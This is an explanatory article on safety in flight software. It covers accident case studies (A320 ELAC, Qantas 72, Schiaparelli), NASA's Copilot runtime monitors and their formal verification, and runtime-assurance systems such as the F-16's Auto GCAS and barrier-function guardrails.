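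The NTSB describes the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor. The NTSB does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026, although the international 12-month target has passed.

Neither Airbus nor the NTSB has explained publicly why L104 was more vulnerable than L103+. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its developers did not protect the critical data well enough, for example by storing it in triplicate. This fits what is known. A monitor channel should catch a flipped bit in the command channel, so a bad command that reached the elevators suggests a gap in the comparison between the two. Airbus's alert also describes the L104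 modification as "supporting safety beyond standard", which sounds like an added function.

Daniels had suggested a similar explanation three days after the recall, in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2025) found it hard to see how new software could make a computer more susceptible, except by removing code that had protected it. Daniels (2025) also quotes a message reporting that Thales told Reuters the function was supported by software outside Thales's responsibility. Daniels's explanation would mean that new data was left unprotected, while Ladkin's would mean that an existing protection was deleted. Comparing the two versions of the code could settle the matter.

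Ordinary tests would probably have missed either mistake, because upsets rarely occur in a computer on the ground at the critical moment. Engineers can instead flip bits on purpose, which is called fault injection. If a program has 10,000 bytes of critical data, flipping each bit at 100 different moments takes 8 million runs. That is a lot for a rig with real hardware but feasible on a large set of simulators.

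### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. STCE quotes the conclusion of *In-flight upset*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, that the accident combined a fault in one of three air data units with a "design limitation" in the flight-control software.

Each unit supplied a measurement of the angle of attack. One began sending brief false spikes, some of them around 50 degrees, when the true angle was about 2. The flight computers normally averaged the first two units' values, which came from sensors on opposite sides of the aircraft. To guard against such spikes, they ignored the new data and held the last good average for 1.2 seconds if one value strayed too far from the middle value of the three. They rejected a unit permanently only if it stayed wrong for more than a second.

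A single short spike therefore did no harm. The trouble came when a second spike was present just as the holding period ended. In simplified form:

| Time after first spike (s) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 0.5 | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| 1.2 | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26° (new average) |

At 26 degrees, a wing would be deep in a stall, so the computers lowered the nose. The middle value of the three units was 2 degrees throughout. The computers were already using that value to detect spikes, but once the hold expired, they went back to the average without checking whether the data were good again.

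Investigators never established why the air data unit failed. STCE says the investigators considered a single event upset extremely unlikely, though their report did not rule it out. Airbus redesigned how the flight computers process angle of attack, which protects against spikes regardless of their cause.

### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. When its parachute opened, the lander swung harder than engineers had predicted, and its rotation sensor reached the top of its measuring range. The sensor correctly flagged its data as saturated, and the flag stayed on for about a second.

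During that second, the navigation software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. A false rotation of 165 degrees per second, held for one second, produces an error of 165 degrees, which is roughly what the agency's inquiry found in 2017. The software therefore estimated that the lander was almost upside down.

The error became fatal when the radar altimeter switched on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software multiplied this by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt to get the altitude. For a measured distance of 5 kilometres, for example, the result would be

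$$5 \times \cos 165^\circ \approx -4.8 \text{ km}.$$

No check rejected a negative altitude. Another check, which compared the radar with the inertial data, worked at first, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had reasoned that the lander couldn't land without its radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway. The software never checked the estimated tilt, which was wrong.

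The software released the parachute because a negative altitude was below the release height. It fired the braking thrusters for three seconds and shut them down at about 3.7 kilometres. The lander fell for about half a minute and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

### What to do with bad data

Both vehicles detected that something was wrong, then acted on the bad data when a timer ran out, even though the timer's expiry was not evidence that the data had recovered. The timers were needed because an aircraft can't fly indefinitely on an old angle of attack, and a lander can't wait for its sensors to agree.

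Holding the last good value works if the quantity changes slowly. An angle of attack from one second ago is usually close enough for an airliner in steady cruise, but a held rotation rate is soon worse than no measurement when a lander is swinging several times a second. Schiaparelli's software might have done better to keep its earlier tilt estimate, mark it as uncertain, and correct it once the lander was hanging steadily under its parachute.

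Switching to another source works if the software can identify the bad one. Qantas's aircraft had three angle-of-attack readings, and two of them agreed. On Schiaparelli, the radar and the inertial estimate disagreed, which wasn't enough to show which was wrong. But the software also had information that the rotation sensor had recently saturated, and it could have been programmed to reject any estimate that put a lander upside down or underground while it was descending under a parachute.

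Shutting down or falling back to safe mode works if the vehicle can survive without the lost function. New Horizons could in July 2015, but Ariane could not do without its second inertial unit after the first had failed. SWE-134 requires the software to be able to reach a safe state, but during a landing there may be no safe state until the vehicle is on the ground. Designers then have to decide before the flight which way of continuing is least dangerous.

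Testers can also test the response as thoroughly as the detection. For Qantas's flight computers, a tester could have fed in two spikes and varied the gap between them from 0.1 to 2 seconds in steps of 0.05, which would have taken 39 runs. If each spike lasted at least a tenth of a second, the computers would have pitched the nose down in some of those runs. But someone would first have had to consider that a faulty unit might send more than one spike.

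## Generating monitors from requirements

Programmers usually write built-in checks by hand, each for a fault they anticipated, such as a spike from one sensor. A runtime monitor generated from a requirement reports any violation of that requirement. For example, if the autopilot doesn't restore the airspeed in time, the monitor reports it whether the cause is an overflow, an engine failure or a fault the programmers didn't anticipate.

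Runtime verification uses monitors to check software while it runs. It covers only the flight in progress, whereas a proof covers every possible flight, but it works on systems too large or complicated to prove correct. NASA has developed open-source tools that generate the monitors, so engineers don't have to translate temporal logic into C by hand.

### From a formula to C code

FRET produces a past-time formula. The engineer then specifies each variable's type and whether the variable is an input, an output or an internal value calculated from others. Ogma translates the formula, piece by piece, into Copilot, a language for writing monitors, and Copilot generates the monitor's C code.

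Perez and colleagues applied all these steps to the airspeed requirement. They defined "flight" as an altitude above zero. This suits a demonstration, but much depends on such definitions. If the altitude were measured from sea level, an aircraft parked in Denver, at about 1,600 metres, would count as flying with no airspeed, and the monitor would report a violation ten seconds after starting.

Everything in Copilot is a stream, an endless sequence with one value per tick of a clock. An external stream takes its values from a variable in the flight software. Ordinary operators work on each value in turn, so "airspeed < 100" turns a stream of numbers into a stream of true and false values. The operator `++` puts fixed values in front of a stream, which delays it. A monitor can detect a drop in airspeed by comparing a stream with a delayed copy of itself:

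| Stream | Tick 0 | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airspeed | 101 | 99 | 98 | 102 |
| low = airspeed < 100 | false | true | true | false |
| earlier = [False] ++ low | false | false | true | true |
| low and not earlier | false | true | false | false |

The last row is true only at the moment of the drop.

The C code delays a stream by storing old values in a ring buffer, a fixed-length array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. Its buffer starts with five values of 19.5 °C. A reading of 38.2 °C replaces the first of them and raises the average to 23.2 °C. That exceeds the thermostat's limit of 21 °C, so the code calls a function to turn off the heating.

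A trigger connects a condition to a function called a handler. Copilot generates the code that tests the condition, and engineers write the handler. On an aircraft, the handler might write to a log or start a recovery.

The flight software runs the monitor by calling a generated function named `step` once per tick. *Copilot 3* (Perez, Dedden and Goodloe, 2020) describes how this function copies the external variables, checks the triggers, updates the buffers and moves each buffer's index forward. Because it copies the variables first, an interruption can't change a value halfway through a calculation. A similarly narrow timing window corrupted NATS's flight data. The generated code has no loops or recursion and never requests extra memory, so engineers can work out its memory use and running time before the flight.

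The monitor still needs code that copies sensor data into the variables it reads, and a mistake in that code could make a correct monitor give wrong results. Ogma can generate this code too, for frameworks such as NASA's Core Flight System, in which separate applications exchange messages.

### The airspeed monitor

At ten samples a second, a violation of FRET's formula means 101 consecutive readings below 100 m/s, the first at the drop itself and the other 100 over the next ten seconds.

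A direct translation would store about 100 old values. A counter gives the same answer with one:

$$c_n = \begin{cases} c_{n-1} + 1 & \text{if the aircraft is flying and } v_n < 100 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The monitor reports a violation when *c* reaches 101. In Copilot, leaving out the declarations of the inputs, this is:

```haskell
count    = mux (flying && airspeed < 100) (previous + 1) 0
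previous = [0] ++ count

spec = trigger "lowSpeedHandler" (count == 101) []
```

Here, `mux` selects the first value if the condition is true and the second if it is false. Suppose that the autopilot recovers from a gust slightly too late, and that every reading between the rows below is under 100 m/s:

| Time since the drop (s) | Airspeed (m/s) | Count | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 100.3 | 0 | |
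| 0.0 | 99.8 | 1 | |
| 0.1 | 99.5 | 2 | |
| 5.0 | 95.2 | 51 | |
| 9.9 | 99.7 | 100 | |
| 10.0 | 99.9 | 101 | Violation |
| 10.1 | 100.2 | 0 | |

A monitor for AP-031's own, slightly stricter wording could report the violation one tick earlier.

FRET's formula also requires the property to have held at every moment so far, so after one late recovery it stays false for the rest of the flight. Perez and colleagues demonstrated this in the flight simulator X-Plane by raising an aircraft's nose until it stalled. The monitor turned on after ten seconds below the threshold and stayed on after the aircraft had recovered. This is convenient for a test engineer who looks at the screen after the flight, but the counter version, which reports each late recovery once, is more useful if something aboard has to respond.

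Copilot measures time in ticks, and the flight software sets how long a tick lasts, so the number 101 is right only at ten ticks a second. If somebody doubled the tick rate but left the monitor unchanged, it would report a violation after five seconds instead of ten. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Copilot*, acknowledge this weakness and suggest letting engineers write properties in terms of real time.

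### The well-clear monitor

A drone has no pilot aboard to look out for other aircraft, so it has to use measurements to stay "well clear" of them. Scott and colleagues wrote a Copilot monitor for a definition of this term developed at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitor uses the other aircraft's current position and velocity relative to the drone to predict its relative path. Unlike the airspeed monitor, it needs no past measurements.

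Let **s** be the relative horizontal position and **v** the relative horizontal velocity. If both aircraft keep flying straight, the time until they are closest horizontally and their distance at that moment are

$$t_{\text{closest}} = -\frac{\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{v}}, \qquad d_{\text{closest}} = |\mathbf{s} + t_{\text{closest}}\,\mathbf{v}|.$$

The monitor also calculates how long the two aircraft will take to reach the same height. It reports a violation if both of these conditions are true:

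- horizontally, the aircraft are already within a distance *D*, or they will pass within *D* in no more than a time *T*;
- vertically, they are already within a height *Z*, or they will be at the same height in no more than a time *T*<sub>z</sub>.

The right limits depend on the drone, so the monitor takes them as inputs. Suppose *D* is 1,200 metres, *T* is 35 seconds, *Z* is 140 metres and *T*<sub>z</sub> is 20 seconds. An aircraft is 3,000 metres ahead and 600 metres to the right, closing at 100 m/s parallel to the drone's path. It is 180 metres above the drone, and the vertical gap is shrinking at 10 m/s.

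| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 3,000 × 100 / 100² | 30 s | 35 s |
| Distance at closest approach | The sideways gap | 600 m | 1,200 m |
| Time to the same height | 180 / 10 | 18 s | 20 s |

The monitor reports a violation while the aircraft are still more than three kilometres apart. It would have done so two seconds earlier, when the aircraft were 20 seconds from reaching the same height. With the distance limits alone, it would have reported the violation about 20 seconds later, only ten seconds before the closest approach.

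The early warning depends on the prediction. If the other aircraft turns, the prediction changes at once, and the warning may come much later. A measurement error of 5 m/s in the sideways velocity also shifts the predicted distance by 150 metres over 30 seconds, so an aircraft predicted to pass at 1,300 metres might really pass at 1,150.

Copilot treats each reading as exact. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* that such tools can therefore give verdicts that seem more certain than they are. Their tool, RLola, calculates with the whole range of values that a sensor's error allows. As long as the real error stays within that range, RLola can't miss a violation, but it gives more false alarms because it also reports possible violations. The researchers found a way to reduce those false alarms, though they tested it on a simulated robot arm, not an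 aircraft.

### Which properties a monitor can decide

A monitor has only the part of the flight that has already happened, and for some requirements that is never enough.

| Requirement | When a monitor can report a violation | When it can report success |
|---|---|---|
| The airspeed always stays above 90 m/s | As soon as it falls to 90 | Only when the flight ends |
| The safety system engages at some point | Only when the flight ends | As soon as it engages |
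| Every drop in airspeed is eventually followed by a recovery | Only when the flight ends | Only when the flight ends |
| Every drop is followed by a recovery within ten seconds | Ten seconds after a drop | Only when the flight ends |

A monitor cannot settle the third requirement during flight. It can't conclude that the requirement has been violated, because low airspeed might still recover, or that it has been satisfied, because the airspeed might drop again and stay low. In theoretical work, which treats executions as endless, such a property is not monitorable. Adding a deadline, as in the fourth row, solves the problem.

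Other requirements can't be checked on a single flight. A failure rate of one per billion hours, for example, describes a very large number of flights, so one failure wouldn't show that the rate was higher.

A deadline also delays some verdicts. If the airspeed recovers after four seconds, the monitor can immediately record that the autopilot corrected that drop. But it can't report a violation until ten seconds have passed, and the aircraft may have stalled by then. Engineers who want an earlier warning have to monitor a different property, such as an airspeed below 95 m/s for one second. That monitor would also report some dips that the autopilot was about to correct.

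Tools differ in how they handle the wait. Some give a third verdict, "undecided". Copilot requires a limit on how far ahead a property refers, and the engineer must delay the incoming data to match. In an example from the Copilot 3 report, a safety system must engage within five ticks of a battery voltage becoming too high. To check this, Perez and colleagues have to delay the safety system's signal by at least four ticks, so the monitor always works with slightly old data. If an engineer forgets the delay, Copilot rejects the program before generating any C.

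### What sampling can miss

Many runtime verification tools insert checks directly into the program they monitor. Pike and colleagues decided against this for avionics, because changing certified code means paying for another evaluation, and the extra instructions can disrupt the program's timing. Their tool, Copilot, instead reads the program's variables at regular intervals.

Because a monitor takes samples, as a flight recorder does, it can miss a brief error between two of them. It can also raise a false alarm if the airspeed briefly reaches 100 m/s between two readings that it counts as low.

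Sensor noise is a more serious problem for the airspeed monitor. Suppose that the aircraft is stuck at 99 m/s, and that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s affects each reading independently. About 2.3% of the readings will be 100 or more, and any one of them resets the counter. The chance that this happens at least once in the 100 readings after the drop is

$$1 - 0.977^{100} \approx 90\%.$$

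The monitor would therefore usually miss the deadline, taking about 40 seconds on average to report a violation instead of ten. Averaging the last five readings, as the thermostat does, would reduce the chance of a false reset to less than one in 1,000. The formula is the same in both cases, so checking the logic would not reveal the difference.

A monitor can also combine samples taken at different times. On a flight in October 2011, Pike and colleagues used a monitor to extract a model aircraft's position from its radio messages. The GPS receiver was updating less often than usual, but the altitude, which came partly from air pressure, kept changing. The monitor therefore combined an old latitude and longitude with a new altitude, and the recorded path looked like a staircase. Checking a geographical limit against such data could give the wrong result even though every value was correct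 when it was measured.

### R2U2 and RTLola

Copilot has two main alternatives in aerospace. One is R2U2, developed largely at Iowa State University. Engineers load the properties it checks as data, separate from the monitor's engine, so they can replace them during a mission without recompiling the engine. This helps when a spacecraft's hardware deteriorates. R2U2 accepts formulas about the future and gives each verdict, with a time attached, as soon as it has enough information. It runs as software or on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. NASA fitted it into spare space on the chip that controls the knee of its Robonaut 2 robot. *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* (Aurandt, Jones and Rozier) describes a version in the Rust programming language with lower overhead.

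RTLola, from Saarland University, is a stream language like Copilot but focuses on statistics over periods of real time. An engineer can ask for the average height over the last two minutes without converting minutes into ticks. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes its use on an unmanned helicopter belonging to the German Aerospace Center. One property raises an alarm if the GPS receiver has sent fewer than ten readings in three seconds. Another compares the GPS position with one calculated from the accelerometer and allows a difference of up to half a metre.

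As printed, that second check would give false alarms very quickly. The monitor adds up acceleration twice to get a position, so a constant error of only 0.01 m/s² in the accelerometer grows to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 10^2 = 0.5 \text{ metres}$$

in ten seconds. A usable version would have to restart the calculation regularly or correct it with other data.

Baumeister and colleagues put three sets of properties on an FPGA and measured how much memory, power and logic each used. None needed more than 600 bytes of memory. They drew at most 156 milliwatts when idle and 2.1 watts at peak, about the same peak as an older Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Each set took up at least 46% of the chip's logic, so all three together probably wouldn't fit. Because the monitor runs on a separate chip, it can't take processor time or memory from the flight software.

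The published figures for Copilot measure code size. In one of Pike and colleagues' projects, about 200 lines of Copilot became nearly 4,000 lines of C, although NASA has since replaced that code generator. These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the properties and hardware were different. An engineer choosing between them would probably care more about whether the aircraft has room for an extra chip and whether the properties are likely to change after launch.

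*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a three-year project in which researchers and the air taxi company Volocopter used RTLola monitors on flight logs, on test benches and during test flights.

### Proving that the monitor's code is right

Copilot's code generator contained design faults. One remedy is to prove the whole generator correct, as CompCert's developers did for most of their compiler. Scott and colleagues chose an approach that requires less work. For each monitor Copilot generates, their tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the C program behaves like its specification.

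For the airspeed monitor, the proof has three parts.

1. **At the start**, the specification's stored count is zero, and so is the number in the C program's buffer.
2. **At each step**, suppose that both hold the same count *c*, whatever it is. Given the same airspeed and the same value of "flying", both calculate *c* + 1 or both calculate zero. They therefore hold the same count afterwards.
3. **At the trigger**, the C program calls the handler exactly when the specification's condition is true.

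Since the two start out equal and every step keeps them equal, they stay equal for a flight of any length. Computer scientists call such a step-by-step match a bisimulation. CopilotVerifier breaks the match into small logical claims and passes them to an automatic solver. For the thermostat, there are five claims about the start and 44 about the step. The 44 consist of ten claims that stored values match, 30 that the program never reads or writes outside its array, and four that the two triggers behave correctly.

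The tool exposed eight faults in Copilot. In some cases the generated C could access memory outside a buffer, and in others it was invalid or wrong. In two cases an operation behaved differently in the C than in the specification. For example, the function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero in C and 0 in the specification. The developers have corrected all eight faults. They already tested Copilot with random programs, but Scott and colleagues think such tests would probably have missed some of the memory errors.

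CopilotVerifier took just under a year to build. It has 1,854 lines of code, and the team added 871 lines to an existing Copilot library. That is very little work compared with the 20 person-years spent on seL4, but CopilotVerifier relied on large existing tools, and monitors without loops are much easier to analyse than an operating system.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't cover the final program in the aircraft. CopilotVerifier uses the compiler Clang to translate the C into an intermediate form and analyses that, with nearly all of Clang's optimisations turned off. At higher settings, Clang replaces an array of length one, such as the airspeed monitor's buffer, with a simple variable, and the tool can no longer find the array. Engineers who turn optimisation on for the flight version have to trust Clang to preserve the program's behaviour.

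They also have to trust the tool's descriptions of how Copilot and the intermediate code behave. The proof doesn't cover the handler either. If an engineer writes one that accidentally overwrites the monitor's buffer, the next verdict may be wrong.

Some proofs need assumptions from the engineer. If the airspeed count *c* were a signed integer, adding one to the largest possible value would have no defined result in C. The tool allows *c* to be any number, so by default it would reject the monitor. The engineer could tell it to assume that the count never gets that high, but it wouldn't check that assumption. An unsigned counter avoids the problem because C defines what happens when it overflows. At ten ticks a second, a 32-bit unsigned counter would overflow after about 13 years of continuous slow flight.

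Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with fractions, is the largest technical gap. By default, CopilotVerifier treats an operation such as division as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. It can then prove that the C program applies the same operations in the same order as the specification. That was enough for the well-clear monitor, where the solver settled the one substantial claim in less than a second. But the proof doesn't show that the results are accurate. When two aircraft have almost the same velocity, the formula for the closest approach divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors could make the answer meaningless in both the specification and the C program.

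The black-box method can also reject correct code. If a specification divides 150 by 255 as two streams, Clang calculates the result in advance and removes the division from the C program. The tool then can't match the program to the specification, and the engineer has to rewrite the specification. A second mode follows the actual rounding rules for basic arithmetic, but it stops if the monitor uses a function such as sine.

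CopilotVerifier performs verification, not validation. It would pass the monitor that mistakes an aircraft parked in Denver for one in flight, because the C code matches the faulty specification. Copilot's interpreter lets engineers try a specification on sample data before they generate any C, and a single test case with an aircraft on the ground at a high-altitude airport would reveal this mistake.

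### Monitors that have flown

The first Copilot flights were experiments in detecting failures of pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. Such failures had been implicated in the loss of an Air France A330 in 2009. Pike and colleagues mounted five pitot tubes on the wings of an Edge 540, a model-sized research aircraft, and connected them to four small computers. Copilot monitors on the computers sampled the pressures 16 times a second, exchanged the values and voted on them.

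The researchers then introduced faults by programming one computer to send different random values to each of the others and by blocking some of the tubes with a cap or sticky tape. With one or two tubes blocked, the three healthy computers agreed on a reasonable pressure. With three blocked, the monitors still met their specification, but the healthy computers agreed on a wrong value because most of the evidence was now false.

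In a second experiment, the team looked for "ghost packets" in the radio messages between an autopilot and its ground station. A ghost packet is a string of bytes inside real messages that looks like a valid message. A receiver that loses the signal and reconnects at the wrong moment could mistake it for a command. The monitor found 32 ghost packets in about 660 megabytes of recordings from ground tests.

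No one had to rely on the monitors for any of this. Goodloe, Scott and Perez say in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that the team never argued to flight safety staff that its early monitors reduced a known hazard. Flight engineers also found the tool clumsy because it couldn't read the grouped data that most flight software uses. The developers eventually rewrote most of the tool.

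NASA engineers later asked for monitors that would protect drones from unsafe actions, and that changed the standard of evidence. At Langley, Scott and colleagues worked with a flight team on a monitoring application for changes of mode. It listened to messages from the drone's other software and gave a warning before a dangerous change took place, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying it, they supplied three kinds of evidence:

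- CopilotVerifier's proof that the C code matched the specification;
- random tests and memory measurements showing that the monitors' use of time and memory was bounded;
- random tests showing that the monitors didn't crash.

The second and third items are ordinary test evidence, with the usual limits, though they are stronger because the generated code has no loops or memory allocation. The flights show that such monitors can get approval and run aboard a drone, but not how well they protect it, because Scott and colleagues don't report how many warnings the monitors gave or how many were false.

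According to Goodloe and colleagues, these monitors count as critical flight software, so NASA's software safety officials must approve them and they must meet the Class C criteria, while Copilot itself can remain in Class D. Perez, Goodloe and Dedden confirm in *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot* that monitors classified as mission support software (Class C) have flown on NASA flights. A tool may therefore be less strictly controlled than the code it generates. This is reasonable only if somebody checks the code each time, as SWE-146 requires for generated code in Class C. CopilotVerifier automates much of that checking.

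The officials also have to understand the evidence, and a list of solver queries means little to most of them. CopilotVerifier can print each claim with an explanation in words, and Scott and colleagues have sketched a diagram that links the top claim, "the C code matches the specification", to the individual results. They describe this work as unfinished and intend to develop it with auditors. Civil certification is further away. Copilot's developers said in 2020 that they had no plans to take it through the FAA's qualification process, so a manufacturer that wanted to use it on an airliner would have to make the case for qualifying it.

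## Handing control to a simpler system when a monitor objects

A monitor that only reports violations leaves someone else to deal with them, which doesn't help if an aircraft is diving towards the ground and its pilot has lost consciousness. In runtime assurance, the monitor can take control from a complex controller, or from a person, and give it to a simpler controller that engineers trust more. The airspeed monitor reports a violation once the deadline has passed, but a monitor that transfers control has to act earlier, while the simpler controller can still prevent the violation.

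### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. They wanted to replace control software on a running system without endangering it if the new version was faulty. In one demonstration, users could upload their own software to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged at its base. If the software was about to let the rod fall, Simplex switched to a simple controller that could still keep it upright.

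Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* explains the principle with sorting. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, while a slow one is easy to prove. A computer can run the fast program, check that the result is in order and contains the original items, and run the slow program only if the check fails. Sha's aviation example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

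Unlike a sorting program, which can start again from the original list, an aircraft can't return to where it was ten seconds ago. Its check therefore has to predict whether the backup could still recover.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard practice for the arrangement in 2017, numbered F3269. It originally covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The main parts are:

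| Part | What it does | Example in a dive |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the aircraft normally | An autopilot with a fault |
| Input manager | Checks the data that the other parts use | Compares two sources of altitude |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is close to a limit | Compares the height with the height needed to recover |
| Switch | Selects which commands reach the controls | Disconnects the autopilot |
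| Recovery function | Flies a trusted manoeuvre | Levels the wings and pulls up |

The complex function may then need less evidence of its own, but a fault in any other part can cause an accident that the complex function would have avoided. For example, if a switch sticks in the recovery position, an otherwise working aircraft can only climb.

### Calculating when to switch

Suppose that an aircraft is sinking at *v* metres per second towards flat ground. The recovery function needs τ seconds to take effect and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at *a*. During the delay, the aircraft loses *v*τ metres. It then takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop sinking, at an average sink rate of *v*/2, so it loses another *v*²/2*a*. At 100 m/s, with a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 40 m/s², the total is

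$$h = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 50 + 125 = 175 \text{ metres}.$$

An acceleration of 40 m/s² is about four times gravity, so the pilot feels about five times their normal weight, or 5 g. The formula treats all of this acceleration as vertical. For an aircraft flying at 250 m/s, a calculation that follows the curved path of a 5 g pull-up gives 132 metres for the second part instead of 125, so the approximation is reasonable in a fairly shallow dive.

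A faulty autopilot can also increase the sink rate between checks. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the autopilot can add 10 m/s to the sink rate every second until the pull-up takes effect. In the worst case, the aircraft passes the limit just after a check, keeps accelerating downwards for 0.6 seconds and reaches a sink rate of 106 m/s, which raises the height needed from 175 to 202 metres. In general, the complex controller may keep control until the next check only if the backup could recover from every state the aircraft might reach by then.

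A larger margin is safer in a real emergency but interrupts normal flying more often. Suppose pilots practising dives at this sink rate begin their own pull-ups at an average height of 260 metres, with a standard deviation of 40 metres.

| Height at which the system takes over | Result if nobody is flying | Normal pull-ups interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | Hits the ground while sinking at 45 m/s | 0.3% |
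| 175 m | Just misses the ground | 1.7% |
| 202 m | Clears it by 27 m | 7% |
| 240 m | Clears it by 65 m | 31% |

Moving the threshold reduces one risk but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to shorten the delay, make the aircraft pull harder or measure its position more accurately. Halving the delay, for instance, would lower the 175 metres to 150.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

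The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses this kind of calculation to protect the aircraft from its pilot's mistakes. Pilots can black out in hard turns, lose track of which way is up, or fly a working aircraft into a hill while concentrating on a target. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into the ground. Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up.

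Its developers ranked three design rules, from highest priority to lowest: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, defend this order and rank preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. A pilot who expects unwanted pull-ups during low-level attacks is likely to switch the system off and lose its protection. To work out what counts as a nuisance, the developers used a version of the recovery that the pilot triggers by hand.

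According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite the addition of several earlier warning systems. The developers concluded that a successful system would have to be "nuisance free" and able to take control.

In testing that ended in autumn 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Engineers chose the dives, so the pull-ups were not a random sample of emergencies. If they had been, the failure rate would be below 0.28% with 99% confidence. The tests still provide far more flight evidence than most runtime assurance systems have.

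The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in September 2014. Since then, by AFRL's undated count, it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when the pilot was already pulling up. AFRL also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into the ground, or nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. This is an estimate of what the system can do. Comparing death rates before and after its introduction would give stronger evidence.

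AFRL doesn't give a count of unwanted activations, so the saves can't show how well the system meets its second rule. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes made after 2010 to the predicted trajectories, recoveries and altitude buffers, which were intended to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations.

The system is still spreading to more aircraft. AFRL says the F-35 got it in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two more aircraft types. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes an upgrade to the F-16 version but gives no new total of saves. Israel will soon install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Taiwanese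 newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up Taiwan's version after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, and that the two sides have been testing new flight software since July.

Large aircraft need a different recovery because they can't pull 5 g. If the upward acceleration is only 10 m/s², the height needed in the earlier example rises from 175 to 550 metres. A monitor that allowed for only a straight pull-up would then interrupt a lot of normal flying near mountains. Turning along a valley may take much less room than climbing out of it. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes flight tests of a heavy-aircraft system that predicts three or five escape paths. Such a system can wait to intervene until only one path is still clear.

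### Blending control on the VISTA F-16

Auto GCAS takes over completely and at the last moment. That suits an unconscious pilot, but it disrupts flight when an aircraft has to operate close to a limit for minutes at a time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that takes over gradually. They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experimental control software.

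Guardrails uses the theory of control barrier functions. A barrier function *h* gives a number that is positive when the aircraft is inside its limits and zero at the boundary. For an altitude floor, *h* can be the height above the floor. The usual rule limits how fast that number may fall:

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h.$$

If α is 0.25 per second, an aircraft 400 metres above the floor is allowed to sink at up to 100 m/s, but at 40 metres the limit is 10 m/s. As long as the aircraft obeys this rule, it never crosses the floor. However, it may not be able to obey, because an aircraft sinking at 100 m/s can't slow its descent instantly. A useful barrier function has to account for the aircraft's limited ability to manoeuvre.

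Guardrails does this by predicting what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began immediately. In these tests, the backup was a level 180-degree turn. Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the predicted state of the aircraft *t* seconds into the manoeuvre, which lasts *T* seconds, and let *h*<sub>b</sub> be positive if the manoeuvre ends in a state that the aircraft can safely maintain. Then

$$h_I = \min\Big\{\,h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h(x_t)\Big\}.$$

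This is the smallest margin along the whole escape path. In the earlier dive, with a pull-up as the backup, the smallest clearance above the ground would be the current height minus 175 metres.

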